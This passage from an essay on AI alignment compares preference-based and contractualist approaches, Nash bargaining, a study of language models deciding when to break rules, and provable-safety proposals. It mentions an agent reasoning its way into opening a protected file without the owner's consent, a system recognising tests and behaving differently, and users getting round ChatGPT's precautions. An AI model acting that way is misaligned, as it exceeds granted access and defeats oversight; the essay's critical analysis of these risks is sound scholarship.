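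Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several responses in case people fail to agree on standards. A machine could follow the standards that people would have agreed to had they negotiated. If a system barely affects outsiders, each group can run its own. Disagreement is more dangerous when systems seriously harm others, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people can agree on at least minimal safety standards in those cases. They argue that people would find it even harder to agree on a ranking of every possible outcome.

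### Simulating the bargain

Franklin, Zhi-Xuan and Gabriel co-wrote *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper by twelve authors led by the psychologist Sydney Levine. The paper is about how a machine could act on an agreement that nobody has time to negotiate. People face the same problem and use shortcuts. They follow a rule from past negotiations, ask what would happen if everyone did the same, or imagine what the others would say if they were present. Levine and colleagues want machines to choose among these methods and spend more effort when the case is unusual or the stakes are high.

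They measure the mutual benefit of an arrangement x by a product,

N(x) = Δu₁(x) · Δu₂(x) · … · Δuₙ(x),

where Δu₁(x) is how much the first person gains compared with having no agreement, and so on. The economist John Nash proposed the formula as a solution to bargaining problems.

Suppose two co-authors share a writing assistant. One plan gives the first a gain of 9 and the second a gain of 1, while another gives each a gain of 4. Russell's sum favours the first plan, by 10 to 8, but the product of their gains favours the second, by 16 to 9. The product also avoids the problem of Alice's lollipops, because nobody has to compare one author's units with the other's. If the first author's scale were a thousand times larger, both products would grow a thousandfold and the second plan would still win.

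That advantage disappears at the next step. To decide how hard to think, the machine chooses the method that maximises the expected value of

N(x) − C,

where C is the cost of using the method. Suppose a simple rule would lead to the first plan and a simulated negotiation, costing 10 more, would lead to the second. The improvement from 9 to 16 isn't worth the cost. On the larger scale the improvement is from 9,000 to 16,000, and now it is. How carefully the machine thinks therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to make their proposal precise.

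They also tested four language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one kind of case, an agent needs a protected file on a shared drive but can't reach the collaborator who owns the file. In the easy half of the cases, following the rule and imagining a negotiation gave the same answer. In the hard half, everyone involved would benefit if the agent broke the rule. The researchers prompted each model in four ways: with no guidance, to apply rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to choose between rules and negotiation.

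All the prompts worked well on the easy cases. The researchers measured effort by the amount of text produced. Applying rules took little effort but often gave the wrong answer on the hard cases. Simulating a negotiation was nearly always right but took the most effort. Models that chose a method for themselves came in between, and the smallest model gained most from the guidance.

The researchers wrote the cases and decided the right answers themselves, based on what an ideal negotiation would produce. High accuracy for simulated negotiation therefore shows that the models can carry out the method, but not that its answers are right. The hard cases also all involve breaking a rule in a way that benefits everybody. A model that has learned to reason "the owner would have agreed" might use the same argument to open a file whose owner would have refused.

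The wider field may be slow to follow. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) took up the critique of preferentism and examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most left values undefined and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

### Who agrees, and on what terms

A bargain reflects the power of the people who make it. Suppose a publisher and a freelance writer can earn 10 between them by licensing stories to an AI company. If neither gets anything without a deal, the product of their gains over having no deal is largest when each takes 5. If the publisher could earn 6 elsewhere, the product is largest when the publisher takes 8 and the writer takes 2, which the writer accepts because it is better than nothing. Gabriel had objected that a machine serving revealed preferences would keep deprived people deprived. A machine serving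 this kind of agreement could do the same.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a more demanding test, under which developers would have to justify a standard to each person on grounds that no one could reasonably reject. The writer could then complain that the split exploits her lack of alternatives. But no formula defines a reasonable complaint, so someone has to judge whether hers is one. Someone also has to speak for young children and future generations, who can't negotiate.

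The paper's argument about incentives also raises a problem for its own proposal. If no developer has a reason to build an impartial machine, it is unclear why one would volunteer to give short-story writers a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that well-designed institutions put anyone who abandons an agreement at a disadvantage, and they call for democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems. Their proposal is therefore partly political, and its success depends on governments and companies as much as on researchers.

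Existing norms may also be unjust. The paper acknowledges that many are oppressive and shape people's preferences against their own interests. It proposes aligning AI with standards that people would accept under fair conditions, which may differ from current norms. That answers the objection in principle, but a hypothetical agreement under fair conditions is about as hard to observe as a choice between Russell's two films. A machine would have to estimate it from what people say and do today, which unjust norms have already shaped. Levine and colleagues suggest taking rules directly from democratic processes and local communities. This is far more practical, but the machine would inherit any flaws in those rules.

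It is also doubtful that agreement fully replaces preferences. In a footnote, Levine and colleagues define mutual benefit "in terms of agents' preferences or welfare". Their formula multiplies people's gains together, so it needs a number for each gain, and a person who can't rank some options has no single utility function to supply it. The 2025 formula thus depends on an assumption that two of its authors had rejected in 2024. They say that much of their account would still hold with a different measure, including Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection. An agreement based on reasons would be a true alternative to preferences, but so far it has no formula that a machine could use.

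### Norms as evidence

Preferentists can explain why norms matter without making them the target of alignment. In his 2022 essay, Russell lists the evidence from which a machine can learn what people want, from choices and commands to "permissions, artifacts, and social structures". A rule against noise after ten at night, for example, is evidence that people want to sleep. Russell adds that a machine will generally avoid changing things whose value to people it doesn't know. Such a machine would be cautious about breaking a custom it didn't understand, even if no designer had told it to respect customs.

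Levine and colleagues give an example that fits both their view and Russell's. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours affected by one New Year's Eve party have been invited and have consented. Levine and colleagues would permit an exception because the rule only approximates what the neighbours would agree to. Russell could permit it because the neighbours' consent is better evidence of their wishes than the rule is.

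The two views lead to different decisions if one neighbour objects to the party. Suppose fifty guests would each gain 1 from it and she would lose 20. The party raises the sum of utilities by 30, so a machine that maximises the sum would allow it. On the bargaining account, there is no agreement because she would be worse off. If guests can transfer benefits to her one for one, each could give up half of their gain. She would then receive 25 and be 5 better off, so both views would allow the party. Without compensation, requiring agreement protects her from a loss imposed for the guests' benefit, but it also lets one person block something that matters a great deal to everyone else.

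Russell's side can also answer the point about thick concepts. Harriet's assistant must understand honesty to predict which letter she would choose, but she might still be the one who decides how much honesty counts against kindness. On this view, values explain her ranking and help a machine learn it, but the machine's goal is still to satisfy the ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead treat preferences as evidence of values. The disagreement would matter most for a machine that already knew Harriet perfectly. Russell would have it weigh what she wants against what others want, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have it also assess whether her reasons were acceptable.

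Treating norms as evidence has a clear advantage when rules are unjust, because a machine can give little weight to a custom that people had no power to change. Their obedience to it shows little about what they want. But the machine needs a good account of power to do this, and the method fails where the custom has also shaped what people want, as the propaganda Russell described does.

### Proof that a machine stays within limits

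Agreed standards are of little use if a machine meets them only while somebody is checking. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024), to which Zhi-Xuan contributed, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot make a dangerous system acceptable, because testers can miss failures and a capable system might recognise the test. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. The paper came out three months before the critique of preferentism, so it was not Russell's reply to that critique.

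Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. It has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

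A specification can include a reward function only if the reward has an upper limit that the system can reach, so that further optimisation earns no more reward. Suppose Harriet's self-driving car can take a route of 30, 25 or 20 minutes, with a risk of serious collision of 0.5, 0.9 or 3 in a million. If the specification allows a risk of at most 1 in a million, it excludes the fastest route. It doesn't favour the slowest route over the middle one for being safer, so Harriet's wish to arrive early can decide between them.

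In this example the specification supplements her preferences, but a specification may even consist of preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues list CIRL among the possible sources of specifications, and suggest requiring proof that the machine is beneficial to the human in the game. They warn that this would bring in the known problems of learning rewards, including the sensitivity to assumptions about human behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann exposed. They place possible specifications on a scale, and the one at the top encodes everything people might want in every context.

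Under their formal definition, however, a specification should express society's criteria for risk, ideally chosen through "collective deliberation". They count it as a benefit that regulators and the public could examine the result. This is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask for, but it fits awkwardly with the first principle of *Human Compatible*, that a machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. If Harriet is having a heart attack, she may want the 20-minute route, and every other driver might be willing to accept the risk. A car with a fixed risk limit would still not take it. Designers could add an exception for emergencies, but they would again be filling gaps in a contract one at a time.

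Russell could defend the limit as something people prefer to have, given how often a machine may misread them. The paper doesn't withdraw his first principle, and a specification leaves open which of the permitted actions a machine should choose. The paper departs from that principle only when the limit conflicts with people's preferences, in which case the limit takes priority.

The guarantee is also only as good as the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of at least

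(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.001, that is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. A very capable assistant would take many more than 1,000 steps, and would act on people, who are harder to model than roads. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a range of ways people might behave and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is safer, but the wider the range, the fewer actions the machine can prove acceptable.

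The roles that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on have a similar limit. People developed the standards for a good assistant with human assistants in mind, who can't hold millions of private conversations at once. A machine that can would need new standards, and someone would have to state them exactly before a verifier could check whether the machine met them. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even "harm" is vague. They expect early successes in simpler cases, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, but no comparable specification exists for the acceptable ways of changing Bob's mind.
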